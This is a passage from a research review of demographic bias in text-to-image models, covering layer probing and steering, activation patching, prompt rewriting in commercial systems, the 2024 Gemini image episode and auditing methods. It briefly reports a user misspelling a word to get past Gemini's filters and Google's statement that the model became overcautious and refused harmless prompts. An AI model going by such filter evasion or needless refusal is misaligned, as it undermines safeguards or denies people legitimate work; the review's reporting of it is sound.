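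This explains how one seed leads to a man and another to a woman, but not why "doctor" produces men more often than "nurse" does. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompt reaches the denoising network only through cross-attention. If prompts for two jobs produce different shares of women from the same seeds, the cause must pass through the cross-attention layers. Self-attention may amplify a slight effect of the word into a consistent picture of a man, but it cannot be the only source of an occupational bias.

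### Testing the layers by steering

To check whether the layers they had found can control the outcome, Zaleska and colleagues added the probe's own direction to the activations:

H_new = H + α · w / ‖w‖

For gender, they steered four self-attention layers, one in the middle of the U-Net and three soon after it, with α set to 10 for men and −10 for women. They started after the first 15 steps because the probes were less accurate before then. They also compared steering after self-attention with steering after cross-attention in the same blocks, and separately fine-tuned each kind of layer. The table gives the fairness discrepancy:

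| Change to Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

For gender, the two steering results correspond to splits of about 76 to 24 and 56 to 44. Both used the same blocks, so depth cannot explain the gap. But each steering vector came from a probe at the position being steered, and a less accurate probe gives a worse direction. Steering after cross-attention may therefore have failed because the vector was poor, even if the cross-attention layers have a large influence.

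The fine-tuning results, by contrast, favour self-attention only for gender. The researchers trained the selected layers on pictures such as a young doctor with the caption "a face of a doctor". Self-attention did worse for age and race, and the age discrepancy ended up larger than before training. This kind of training links a word to an attribute, which may suit cross-attention better.

Like DiffLens, the method pushed each batch towards a randomly chosen group. The results therefore show that these layers can control gender, but they are weaker evidence that the bias arises there.

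Zaleska and colleagues' debiasing method has mixed results against earlier methods, although they describe it as superior. Their main comparison lists discrepancies of 0.087 for gender, 0.133 for age and 0.266 for race, compared with 0.046, 0.049 and 0.401 for DiffLens. The new method did better than DiffLens only for race, where two other methods did better still. Zaleska and colleagues also took the figures for the other methods and the unmodified generator from the paper by Shi and colleagues instead of running everything in one setup, so small differences between the methods are hard to interpret. The new method's result for age was 0.133 in one comparison and 0.273 in another.

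### Results on larger generators

On SDXL, Zaleska and colleagues studied a different kind of default. The prompt "a photo of the USA president" usually produced Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. The probes picked out 20 of the 70 self-attention layers, and the researchers steered 100 images towards Obama:

| Layers steered | Images showing Obama | Similarity to the original image |
|---|---|---|
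| 20 with the best probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

The selected layers balance control against damage to the picture well. The 51% for random layers is harder to judge, because it includes images that would have shown Obama anyway. If few images would have, control over the president's identity is spread widely through the network.

SANA is a diffusion transformer with separate self-attention and cross-attention layers. Steering 6 of its 20 self-attention layers changed gender and disturbed the background less than steering all 20, though the only evidence is example pictures. In FLUX, steering the image side of ten blocks toward women raised their share from 61% to 98%, and steering toward men raised theirs from 39% to 95%. The probing method therefore works on a multimodal transformer, but self-attention and cross-attention can't be compared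 in FLUX because it has only joint attention.

### Patching between stated attributes

Chen and colleagues patched one layer at a time between same-seed runs, for example from a target run for a female doctor into a source run for a male doctor. They copied only the layer's output for the image patches, and only early in the process, while t falls from 1.0 (pure noise) to 0.7. The causal score of layer l is

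C(l) = 1 − LPIPS(patched image, target image)

LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two pictures look, with 0 for identical pictures. Suppose the original pictures of the two doctors are 0.50 apart. If patching one layer reduces the distance to 0.30, that layer scores 0.70 (1 − 0.30). A layer whose patch changes nothing still scores 0.50, so only the differences between layers' scores are informative.

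The scores peaked clearly at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 out of 57 in FLUX.1-dev, and at layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3. Chen and colleagues call these layers semantic binding hubs.

The scores are causal evidence because the patch changes the model, but they measure the whole picture, not only the person's gender. Chakraborty and colleagues found in their same-seed pairs that changing "man" to "woman" also changes pose, gaze and activity, and that the layout settles early. A layer that transfers only the woman's pose would bring the patched picture closer to the target and get a high score, even if the doctor remained a man. Counting how often the gender changes would avoid this problem. The researchers also averaged the scores for gender and race, which could hide layers that matter for only one of them.

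### The roles of the hub layers

To find out what the hubs do, Chen and colleagues measured two properties of the attention in each layer. One is how widely attention is spread over the image. If P(i) is the share of attention that patch i receives from the other patches, and N is the number of patches, the spread is

G = − Σᵢ P(i) · log P(i) / log N

G is 1 if all patches receive equal attention and 0 if a single patch receives all of it. The other measure is how strongly image patches draw on the word for the gender or race. It multiplies their attention to this word by the length of its value vector, so a word with high attention but little content gets a low score.

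| Proposed role | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the coarse structure, with widely spread attention | 2 | 0, 1 |
| Bring the stated attribute into the image | 18 | 3 |
| Spread the attribute across the picture | 54 | from 19 on |

Layer 26 of FLUX.1-dev doesn't fit this scheme because it has a high causal score but little attention activity. Chen and colleagues suggest that feed-forward networks, which process each position separately, refine the attribute in the layers after it, before layer 54 spreads it.

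The patching results support the claim that these layers matter, but their roles are inferred from attention patterns alone. A layer with widely spread attention could be doing something other than setting up the structure. Layer 18's position does fit the middle role. According to *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), FLUX.1 begins with 19 blocks in which text and image have separate weights, followed by 38 in which they share weights. Counting from zero, layer 18 is the last block with separate weights. It is unclear whether this position or the content of the attribute explains the layer's high score.

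### Feedback from the image to the text

In a multimodal transformer, the image being generated can also affect how the model represents the words of the prompt. Chen and colleagues suspected that this reinforces stereotypes. Once the image starts to look like a man, the representation of "doctor" might also shift towards a man and push the image further in that direction.

The researchers tested this on Stable Diffusion 3 with three prompts per occupation, all run with the same seed: one neutral, one with the stereotypical attribute and one with the opposite attribute. Early in generation, the text representation of the neutral prompt became more similar to that of the stereotypical prompt than to that of the opposite one. They also drew an axis between the representations of the two explicit prompts, and the neutral prompt's representation moved towards the stereotypical end.

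This drift alone does not show that the image influences the text representation. The text encoder's embedding of "doctor" may already lean towards men, and the transformer's text side could amplify that lean without using the image. A later test by Chen and colleagues gives stronger evidence. When they steered only the image patches towards the less stereotypical group, the text representation moved in that direction too, so the change must have travelled from image to text.

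Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*. They studied prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book", for which FLUX.1-dev sometimes leaves out one of the objects. They used probes on the model's representation of the word for an object to predict whether that object would appear. Probes in the early layers did little better than chance, but the best probe in the middle layers reached 91%, presumably because the representation by then included information from the image.

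It is less clear that the feedback strengthens whatever the image already shows. Baek and colleagues pushed the words' representations towards the state that indicates a missing object. The object then appeared more often, and the average score on prompts with two to six objects rose from 0.47 to 0.61. If the loop simply reinforced itself, the object should have disappeared more often. The model seems to use the text representation to correct the picture here. Gender may work differently, since a neutral prompt gives the model nothing to correct.

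A direct test would be to stop the words from attending to the image patches and count the men and women again. If the share of men among doctors fell, the feedback would be part of the cause. If it stayed the same, the words would only reflect what the picture shows.

### Steering the hub layers

Chen and colleagues' debiasing method, FairFlow, learns one vector c for each hub layer and each attribute. Training makes the steered source run resemble the target run:

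loss = ‖h_steered − h_target‖² + 0.2 · ‖o_steered − o_target‖² + 0.01 · ‖c‖²

Here h is the image activations at the hubs, averaged over layers, and o is the network's prediction at that step. The last term keeps the vectors short, which makes them less likely to encode incidental differences such as lighting. During generation, FairFlow adds α · c to the activations in the early steps and then rescales them to their original length.

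The test used 100 occupations with six seeds each, and a face classifier labelled the results. With k groups and shares pᵢ, the fairness score is

F = 1 − Σᵢ |pᵢ − 1/k| / (2 · (1 − 1/k))

Unlike the fairness discrepancy, F is 1 for equal shares and 0 if only one group appears.

| Generator and attribute | Original | FairFlow | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, gender | 0.084 | 0.600 | 0.486 |
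| FLUX.1-dev, race | 0.164 | 0.489 | 0.464 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, gender | 0.113 | 0.597 | 0.648 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, race | 0.176 | 0.656 | 0.468 |

If the score pools all the images, 0.600 for gender means a 70 to 30 split. If it is an average over occupations, 0.600 is better than it looks, because with only six pictures per job, a generator that drew men and women with equal probability would average about 0.69. Only Fair Diffusion beat FairFlow, on gender in Stable Diffusion 3, but with much worse image quality.

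In an ablation on Stable Diffusion 3, intervening on random layers instead of the hubs still raised fairness to 0.430 for gender and 0.506 for race, a gain about two thirds as large as FairFlow's. The hubs are better places to intervene, but other layers also influence gender and race.

How the vectors were found mattered even more. When the researchers used the plain difference between target and source activations, the score for gender was 0.090, slightly below the unmodified model's. Haas and colleagues had been able to change a person's gender using such differences in the U-Net's bottleneck. A vector that works only after optimisation may change the picture in a way that the model doesn't use by itself, so FairFlow's success is weaker evidence of where the bias originates than the patching results are.

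### From U-Nets to transformers

DiffLens and SCALEX depend on a layer that compresses the picture into a coarse summary. Transformers such as FLUX.1 have no such layer. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, all 57 of FLUX.1's blocks process the same 1,024 image patches. No single block is the obvious place to look for a direction that describes the whole person, so an audit has to search through them.

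Methods that change cross-attention run into a different problem in models with joint attention. In later blocks, the keys and values of a word like "doctor" already contain information from the image, so replacing them removes that information too. This doesn't happen in a U-Net, where the image has no influence on the word's keys and values.

*RespoDiff* (2025) adapts its debiasing method, built for the U-Net's bottleneck, to a smaller version of FLUX by applying it to the text representations instead. This reduced gender bias, but the adapted method no longer tests whether the image side holds a similar direction. Shi and colleagues left diffusion transformers to future work.

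Probes transfer more easily because they need only activations and labels. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) used a gender classifier trained on the middle layer of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 to search for prompts that produce skewed images. But *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) found that changing particular blocks in FLUX.1-dev affected particular attributes, such as texture and colour, and that these links did not match those in Stable Diffusion 3.5. An auditor therefore has to locate the layers again for each transformer.

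### Do stated and unstated attributes use the same layers?

Chen and colleagues located their hubs using explicit words for gender and race, but the bias they want to remove appears when the prompt contains no such words. If Zaleska and colleagues are right that these two cases involve different mechanisms, the hubs might be the wrong layers to audit for defaults.

Zaleska and colleagues' main evidence is a set of probes that tried to tell whether a picture came from an open prompt or an explicit one. For pictures of men, the open prompt was "a photo of a person" and the explicit one "a photo of a man". Chance is 50%:

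| Explicit prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "a photo of a man" | 62% |
| "a photo of a woman" | 71% |
| "a photo of a younger person" | 89% |
| "a photo of a sad person" | 57% |

The activations differ, but any change of wording is likely to affect them. A probe might distinguish "a photo of a person" from "a picture of a person", but that wouldn't show that the model has separate mechanisms for photos and pictures. Probe accuracy is also low for men and sad people.

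Another result in the paper suggests that the two cases overlap. Steering vectors from open prompts controlled gender about as well as those from explicit prompts, with a gender discrepancy of 0.089 compared with 0.087, and they changed the rest of the picture less. The paper's main comparison with DiffLens apparently used the vectors from explicit prompts, because the gender figures reported there exactly match the figures for those vectors.

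Experiments on colour show that a default can also come from the words in the prompt. FLUX.1 [schnell], a fast version of the model, often draws "a white stop sign" in red. Mazur and colleagues traced which features in the text and the image affect a feature for red. Features on the words "stop sign" increased its activity, while those for the requested colour reduced it. Over eight prompts of this kind, the model produced the requested colour in 36% of images. Suppressing the red feature raised this to 56%. Also suppressing three of the text features from the trace raised it to 82%, but destroyed the object in 14% of images. The prompt didn't ask for red, so the association must have come at least partly from the name of the object. The word "doctor" might lead a model to draw a man in the same way, but these prompts named a competing colour, whereas a prompt for "a doctor" doesn't name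 a competing gender.

### Readable information and causal influence

High probe accuracy shows that an attribute can be read from a layer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed that an attribute's readability can differ greatly from its causal influence. They trained a vision transformer to count simple shapes, and compared probes with patching. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the image patches that contained shapes. Yet copying the activations of one such patch from a picture with two shapes into the run for a picture with one changed the answer from one to two. In the final layers, probes on these patches were over 90% accurate, but copying their activations no longer had any effect.

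Something similar could happen with gender. A late layer might clearly record a choice that earlier layers have already made, and a probe would rank that layer highly. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives a milder example from a model that processes both text and images. A probe worked well throughout the first 16 layers, but interventions had by far the strongest effect at one of them.

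Low accuracy is ambiguous too. With a fixed prompt and a sampler that adds no further randomness, the seed determines the whole picture, so the information about gender is present from the start, even when a simple probe on averaged activations can't recover it yet. More elaborate tools can recover some details earlier. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5. At step 6 of 28, it could already describe many details that the prompt had left open, and did so better than a vision-language model given the unfinished picture. Layout and lighting were readable early, while clothing, hair and colour became much easier to read later.

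*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that when patching finds one set of components that changes a behaviour, other sets may change it too. The important components can also depend on the attribute. Yamamoto and colleagues scored 1,375 components for five attributes, such as the colour of a door. Swapping the 32 with the highest scores changed the attribute in 86% of images, compared with 13% for random components. One feed-forward network in the first block was important for all five attributes, but most of the other top components differed between attributes.

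### An experiment that could decide

The disagreement calls for patching between two runs that share an open prompt but produce different genders. The difficulty is that the same prompt and seed always give the same picture, while two unrelated seeds give pictures that differ in everything. A researcher could get around this by mixing the noise of a seed that produces a man, z_m, with that of a seed that produces a woman, z_w:

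z(θ) = cos θ · z_m + sin θ · z_w

At 0° this is the man's noise, at 90° it is the woman's, and every mixture in between is still valid random noise. Somewhere in between, the image generated for "a photo of a doctor" switches from a man to a woman. Two runs just before and just after the switch use the same prompt and start from almost identical noise.

The researcher would then copy the output of each attention layer from one run to the other, and record how often the doctor's gender changes. The same test on "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", with one shared seed, would show which layers matter for stated gender. Probes trained on the open prompt would supply the accuracy of each layer. The possible results have different implications:

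| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Self-attention changes the unstated gender, and cross-attention only the stated one | The two cases use different routes, as Zaleska and colleagues argue |
| The same layers change both | Explicit words are a fair way to find the layers behind a default |
| A layer with an accurate probe changes neither | Gender is readable at that layer but has little influence there |

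Copying activations between two runs that both show men would show how often patching changes the apparent gender by accident. The researcher should also patch groups of neighbouring layers, because the rest of the network might undo a change to a single layer. Faces close to the switch in apparent gender may look androgynous and be unusually easy to change, so the researcher would need to check the result on pairs further apart. In a multimodal transformer, the researcher can separate what each image patch receives from the words and what it receives from other patches, as Yamamoto and colleagues did when scoring components.

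Even this experiment would identify only the layers that affect whether a single picture shows a man or a woman. To find the layers that contribute to the skew across many pictures, the researcher could patch between "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a person", neither of which mentions gender. Suppose 90 of 100 pictures generated from the "doctor" prompt show men. If copying one layer's output from the "person" runs into the "doctor" runs reduced this to 70, and the pictures still showed doctors, that layer would carry part of the association between doctors and men.

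## Prompt rewriting and closed commercial systems

Experiments on a model's layers start from a prompt the researcher wrote, but in many commercial systems a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. Researchers call this step prompt revision. An auditor who tests only the image model will miss any bias that the rewriting adds.

### How three systems rewrite prompts about different places

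Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, audited the rewriting itself. They wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room", with 20 in each of 14 areas, including housing, religion and policing. They added a place to each prompt and, where necessary, translated it into a language people use there. Native speakers checked the translations. The 31 pairings of language and place, which covered 15 languages, gave 280 × 31 = 8,680 prompts, or 8,960 including the originals.

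The researchers sent these prompts to OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. All three systems returned the revised prompt along with the picture. One of the Arabic prompts, "a person doing sports in Egypt", names no sport, city or scenery, but DALL-E 3's rewriter changed it to someone of Egyptian descent running along the Nile in Cairo, with the pyramids in the background. For "an opposition politician in Australia", the rewriter added the Sydney Opera House and a koala in a eucalyptus tree.

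The first of the study's three measures is how far naming a place moves the revised text away from the version without a place:

markedness = 1 − cos[e(revision without a place), e(revision with a place)]

Here, e is a sentence embedding. For the Egyptian prompt, the formula compares the scene by the Nile with the system's revision of plain "a person doing sports". Average markedness was lowest for the United States, at 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. In DALL-E 3, it reached 0.47 for Finland with prompts in Finnish. Places in the Middle East and North Africa also scored high.

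Urman and colleagues conclude that the systems treat the United States as closest to the default. But language may explain part of the ranking. The prompts without a place are in English, as are those for the United States and the United Kingdom, but those for Finland and Egypt are not. GPT-Image also returned 52.6% of its revised prompts in languages other than English, which the researchers had to translate back into English before comparing them. A system should draw different things for different places, so a high score is not in itself a fault.

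The second measure, cultural flattening, shows whether a rewriter uses the same few words for a place whatever the subject. A program lists the words that the rewriter added, leaves out place names, and finds the words that are common for one place but rare for others. The score is the average of two shares:

flattening = ½ · (distinctive words as a share of all added words + share of prompts with at least one of the ten most distinctive words)

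The first share counts each different word once. "Pyramid" is the most distinctive word for Egypt in all three systems, so the picture of the runner counts towards the second share. If 18% of the words added for a place are distinctive and 90% of its prompts contain a top-ten word, the score is (0.18 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.54.

The real figures for Switzerland and Finland are similar. Only 15 to 22% of the added words were distinctive, but top-ten words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared in 77 to 96% of the revised prompts. Finland had the highest score, 0.55, with Swedish prompts in GPT-Image. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages. The most flattened places were wealthy European countries, which doesn't fit a simple division between the West and the rest of the world.

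The ranking also depends on how the two shares are combined. Urman and colleagues want a high score to require both shares to be high, and say they chose the arithmetic mean to penalise an imbalance. The arithmetic mean doesn't penalise an imbalance, but the geometric mean does. Under the arithmetic mean, a place with shares of 0.18 and 0.90 scores 0.54, while a place with shares of 0.40 and 0.50 scores 0.45. Under the geometric mean, the first place scores 0.40 and the second scores 0.45, so their order reverses.

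For the third measure, the researchers read the 20 most distinctive words for each place and judged whether they matched familiar stereotypes. Saudi Arabia was associated with deserts and palms, and Mexico with cacti and mariachi bands. The systems didn't share every stereotype, since "sombrero" is among the top ten words for Mexico in DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 but not in GPT-Image. The researchers acknowledge that people from these places might judge the words differently.

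### Separating the rewriter from the image model

A stereotype in the revised prompt would matter less if the image model drew pyramids for "Egypt" anyway. To test this, Urman and colleagues took prompts in their original form and in GPT-Image's revised form and gave both to two open generators without a revision step, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev. The same model drew both versions with the same settings, so its own associations cannot explain a consistent difference between them. The researchers used only English prompts, for Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. A vision-language model then described every picture, and they counted the words in the descriptions:

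| Place and word | FLUX.2: original → revised | SDXL: original → revised |
|---|---|---|
| UK, "union" (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% → 40.1% | 2.2% → 18.2% |
| UK, "decker" (as in double-decker bus) | 5.5% → 16.1% | 1.1% → 12.8% |
| Australia, "desert" | 0.0% → 14.3% | 1.5% → 9.6% |

An auditor who tested FLUX.2 without the prompt rewriter would find the British flag in about 12% of the pictures. With the rewriter, the flag appears in 40%, so rewriting accounts for more than two thirds of those flags.

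In each generator, 13 words became significantly more common and one or two became rarer. Some of these words, such as "sunset", are hardly stereotypes. For India, the image models produced bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, while the revision added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. The image model and the prompt revision can therefore both contribute stereotypes of the same country.

The markedness of the pictures also rose, but this is weaker evidence. The researchers seem to have compared all the pictures with ones from unrevised prompts, in which case any added detail, cultural or not, would increase the distance. In FLUX.2, the typical increase was largest for the United States, the place the rewriters mark least.

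The experiment tested only one rewriter, a small language model called gpt-5.4-nano, which the researchers selected. GPT-Image's image model might also respond to the revised text differently from the open generators. Imagen 4 would allow a more direct test because developers can turn its rewriter off, according to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*. An auditor could therefore compare the same commercial image model with and without it.

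An audit of the image model would also miss refusals, which are part of the surrounding software. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of political prompts for mainland China, written in Chinese, and 50% of those for Russia, written in Russian, but under 17% for the English-speaking places. Imagen 4 refused none of the prompts. A refused prompt produces no picture or revised text, so it also drops out of the other measures.

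### Instructions inside open models

Some generators reinterpret a prompt without writing out a revised version. Several newer open models use a language model as their text encoder and give it a built-in instruction, called a system prompt, about how to interpret the user's words. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) encoded job prompts such as "A botanist" with and without this instruction. Removing the instruction weakened the gender associations in the text embeddings. The language model also used gendered terms less often when the researchers had it turn its internal representation back into words.

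In one study, four generators with a language model as encoder produced more skewed images than four without one. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the encoder may not be the cause. The decoded text and the pictures agreed on demographic attributes in 64% of cases, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would agree by chance. For gender, if 75% of the texts and 75% of the pictures depicted men, unrelated pairs would agree 62.5% of the time.

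Removing the instruction is the more informative test because the user's prompt stays the same. It requires control over the text encoder, which Park, An and colleagues had because the models are open.

### Demographic changes that OpenAI has documented

Some companies deliberately change the demographics of the people in their models' images. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique for DALL-E 2 that took effect when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied. In the announcement, OpenAI said it applied the technique "at the system level" but didn't explain how it worked.

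OpenAI was more open about DALL-E 3. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how ChatGPT rewrites a user's request before the image model receives it. The people in early testers' images were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting "to specify more diverse descriptions of people". In one possible example, collected by Urman and colleagues, the rewriter turned the prompt "a family" into a description of an East Asian mother, a white father, and three children who were Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern. An audit of the finished picture might credit the image model with diversity that came from the rewritten prompt.

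OpenAI warned that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning and carry biases of its own. In one example, a prompt about tiny potato kings gained a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles. The company also scored several set-ups on how well they achieved the behaviour it wanted. Tuning the instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second rewriting step raised it to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched the version with 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience. (The scores have no meaning except in comparison with each other.)

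OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares DALL-E 3 with its successor, 4o image generation. The prompts described people without stating their gender or race, as in "a doctor":

| Measure, for prompts about one person | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |

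The 86% figure for men seems to contradict the earlier finding that DALL-E 3's people were mostly female. The earlier figure came from images that test users requested, so the prompts may explain the difference. A footnote suggests that OpenAI ran DALL-E 3 through a chat model in this comparison. If that model rewrote the prompts as in ChatGPT, the rewriting still left a large skew.

### The Gemini images of February 2024

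Google added image generation to its Gemini app in early February 2024, using its Imagen 2 model. Later that month, users began posting generated historical pictures with implausible people. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* describes the results of a request for a German soldier in 1943, which appear to show Black, Asian and Indigenous people in Nazi uniforms. The user had misspelled "soldier" to get past Google's filters. Other pictures showed America's Founding Fathers as people of colour, and Quartz reported that a request for a pope returned a woman and a Black man. These screenshots show that the errors occurred, but not how often.

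*Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics, including Elon Musk, called Google "woke". On 22 February, Google announced that it was pausing Gemini's generation of images of people. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems, such as violent or sexually explicit images, and to show a range of people for prompts like "football players". This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

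Google documented what it had wanted and what went wrong, but not what caused the errors. "Tuning" could mean further training of the image model, instructions to a language model that rewrites prompts, or both. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* attributed the errors to the chatbot rewriting users' prompts to add diversity. OpenAI's documented practice makes this plausible, but it isn't evidence about Google's system. The pictures don't show which explanation is right, because an image model that faithfully followed a request for "racially diverse German soldiers" would produce such pictures, and so would one that Google had trained to vary skin tone. The revised prompts from that time, if there were any, would help distinguish these explanations.

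Raghavan promised that Google would test the feature extensively before turning it back on. In March 2026, Google's newer Imagen 4 produced a picture for every prompt in the audit by Urman and colleagues, including many that asked for people. But the researchers used Google's developer interface, not the Gemini app.

OpenAI has since published a test for similar errors. It uses prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which only one demographic result counts as correct. According to OpenAI, the expected attributes appeared 92% of the time for DALL-E 3 and 97% for 4o image generation. The test covers only groups that OpenAI considers uniform, so it doesn't measure how a system handles a historical group that was mixed but unequal.

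### What each level of access allows

Different kinds of access answer different questions about a skew:

| The auditor has | What the auditor can test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | Who appears, and how, in the system that people use | Whether the rewriter or the image model is responsible |
| Images and revised prompts | What the rewriter adds, and how the added words affect an open generator | Which part of the image model responds to those words |
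| Weights and activations | Which word vectors, layers or built-in instructions change the picture | Whether the association was already in the training images |
| Training data | Whether the output is more skewed than the data | Whether different data would have changed the output, unless someone retrains the model |

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than a system's outputs. Auditors can't test every possible input, so the result depends on which ones they choose. With outputs alone, they also can't study components such as input filters separately. A developer who knows the test can correct the tested cases without fixing the underlying problem. For example, a company could have its rewriter balance the genders for every job in a public benchmark, while other jobs stayed as skewed as before.

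*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats access to a system's outputs as the minimum for an informative audit, because testing outputs works whatever the system's design and shows how the system behaves in practice. In the Gemini episode, for example, an auditor with all of Imagen 2's weights but no access to the app could have missed the errors if a rewriter caused them. Output access also avoids some of the risks of deeper access.

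Developers restrict deeper access partly because it could leak sensitive information, including the model's weights. Google also told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who quote this statement, call the claim unsubstantiated. To reduce the risk of leaks, they propose secure research facilities, legal agreements, and interfaces that let auditors analyse a model without copying its weights.

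Showing auditors the revised prompts carries less risk, because it doesn't reveal the weights. It could still help outsiders work out a company's rewriting strategy, as Urman and colleagues acknowledge about their own dataset.

### Access in late 2026

Developers who build on commercial generators can see more of the prompt rewriting than ordinary users can. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, its main language model automatically revises prompts for the image tool, and developers can read the revised prompt in a field called "revised_prompt". OpenAI also lets developers call its current image models, the GPT-Image-2.5 series, directly. An auditor could compare the two routes, provided the direct one involves no hidden revision.

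Google Cloud returns the rewritten prompt only if the original is shorter than 30 words, so auditors can't see how longer prompts are rewritten. Around March 2026, xAI's system began returning an empty field in place of the rewritten prompt, so Urman and colleagues had to leave that system out of their audit.

OpenAI's recent safety reports contain less about demographic bias than its earlier ones. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) include no test of it and deal mainly with prohibited content, biological risks and the labelling of AI-made images. Images 2.0 also introduced a thinking mode, in which the system can reason about a basic prompt and search the web before it makes the picture, so a revised prompt might not show everything the system did beforehand.

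The card for Images 2.5 describes the training data only in general terms, as material from the public internet, partner companies, users and human trainers. Neither card mentions giving outside auditors access to weights or activations. To examine activations, auditors still have to use open models such as FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, whose associations may differ from those of the commercial systems.

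## How prompts, labels and scores shape an audit

Even an auditor with full access to a generator has to decide which prompts to test, how to label the people in the images and what to compare the counts with. Each choice can change the result, and some can hide a bias completely.

### Prompts that an auditor supplies

Many audits use a list of bare job titles and count the same few attributes for each. Later methods automated the choice of attributes. Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, started from any prompt and asked the language model GPT-3 how images for it might be skewed. For "a philosopher", its answers included culture, gender and facial expression. GPT-3 also wrote counterfactual prompts that specified one option, such as a female philosopher, and the generator made 48 images for each prompt. A vision-language model then answered questions about every image, and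 the researchers compared two sets of images by the overlap in the answers:

overlap = Σ min(count in set 1, count in set 2) / Σ max(count in set 1, count in set 2)

Suppose 40 of the 48 philosophers are men and 8 are women. Counting only these two answers, the overlap is 40/56 = 0.71 with a set of 48 men and 8/88 = 0.09 with a set of 48 women. More unequal overlaps mean a stronger bias.

Human reviewers agreed with 90% of the possible biases GPT-3 named for 100 prompts. But GPT-3 named only 54% of the biases that people considered possible, or 87% when counting only common societal biases such as gender.

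*OpenBias* (2024) starts from a collection of captions. A language model proposes biases that might appear in images of them, the generator makes images from the captions, and a vision-language model answers questions about the images. This method can find biases that nobody listed in advance, but only for the captions an auditor supplies.

### Searching for biased prompts

Bias-Guided Prompt Search (BGPS), which *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* introduced in December 2025, writes the prompts as well. A language model continues a phrase such as "A photo of a person working as a", with instructions not to mention gender. It adds a word or part of a word at a time, and at each step the program compares about 100 unfinished prompts. It feeds each one to the generator's U-Net together with ten half-denoised images, and classifiers from DiffLens estimate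 from the bottleneck activations whether the pictures will show men or women. When the search is for men, the score of a prompt s is

J = log P(s) + λ · log(average probability of "male" over the ten images)

P(s) is the probability that the language model gives the prompt, and including it keeps the text readable. λ sets the weight of the classifier. Suppose the ending "with a kind smile" has a probability of 0.02 and a classifier average of 0.5, while "with intense focus" has a probability of 0.01 and an average of 0.8. With λ = 1, the scores are −4.6 and −4.8, so the smile ending scores higher. With λ = 10, they are −10.8 and −6.8, so the focus ending scores higher. The program keeps the ten best candidates and continues. An older technique that optimised prompts for the classifier alone produced text such as "nurse kerala matplotlib tbody".

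The researchers tested the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two versions treated for bias, one with a fine-tuned text encoder and one with DiffLens. They collected 100 prompts per search, discarded those that revealed a gender, and generated ten images from each of the others. The table shows the share of men:

| Prompts | Original | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard job prompts | 53% | 49% | 31% |
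| Language model alone | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model told to favour men subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| BGPS, searching for men | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The fine-tuned model looks balanced on the standard prompts, which come from the same work as the fine-tuning method, but the skew towards men returns with other prompts. A language model given a simple instruction exposed nearly as much of this skew as the search did. In DiffLens, the simple instruction had little effect, but the signals from the activations made a clear difference.

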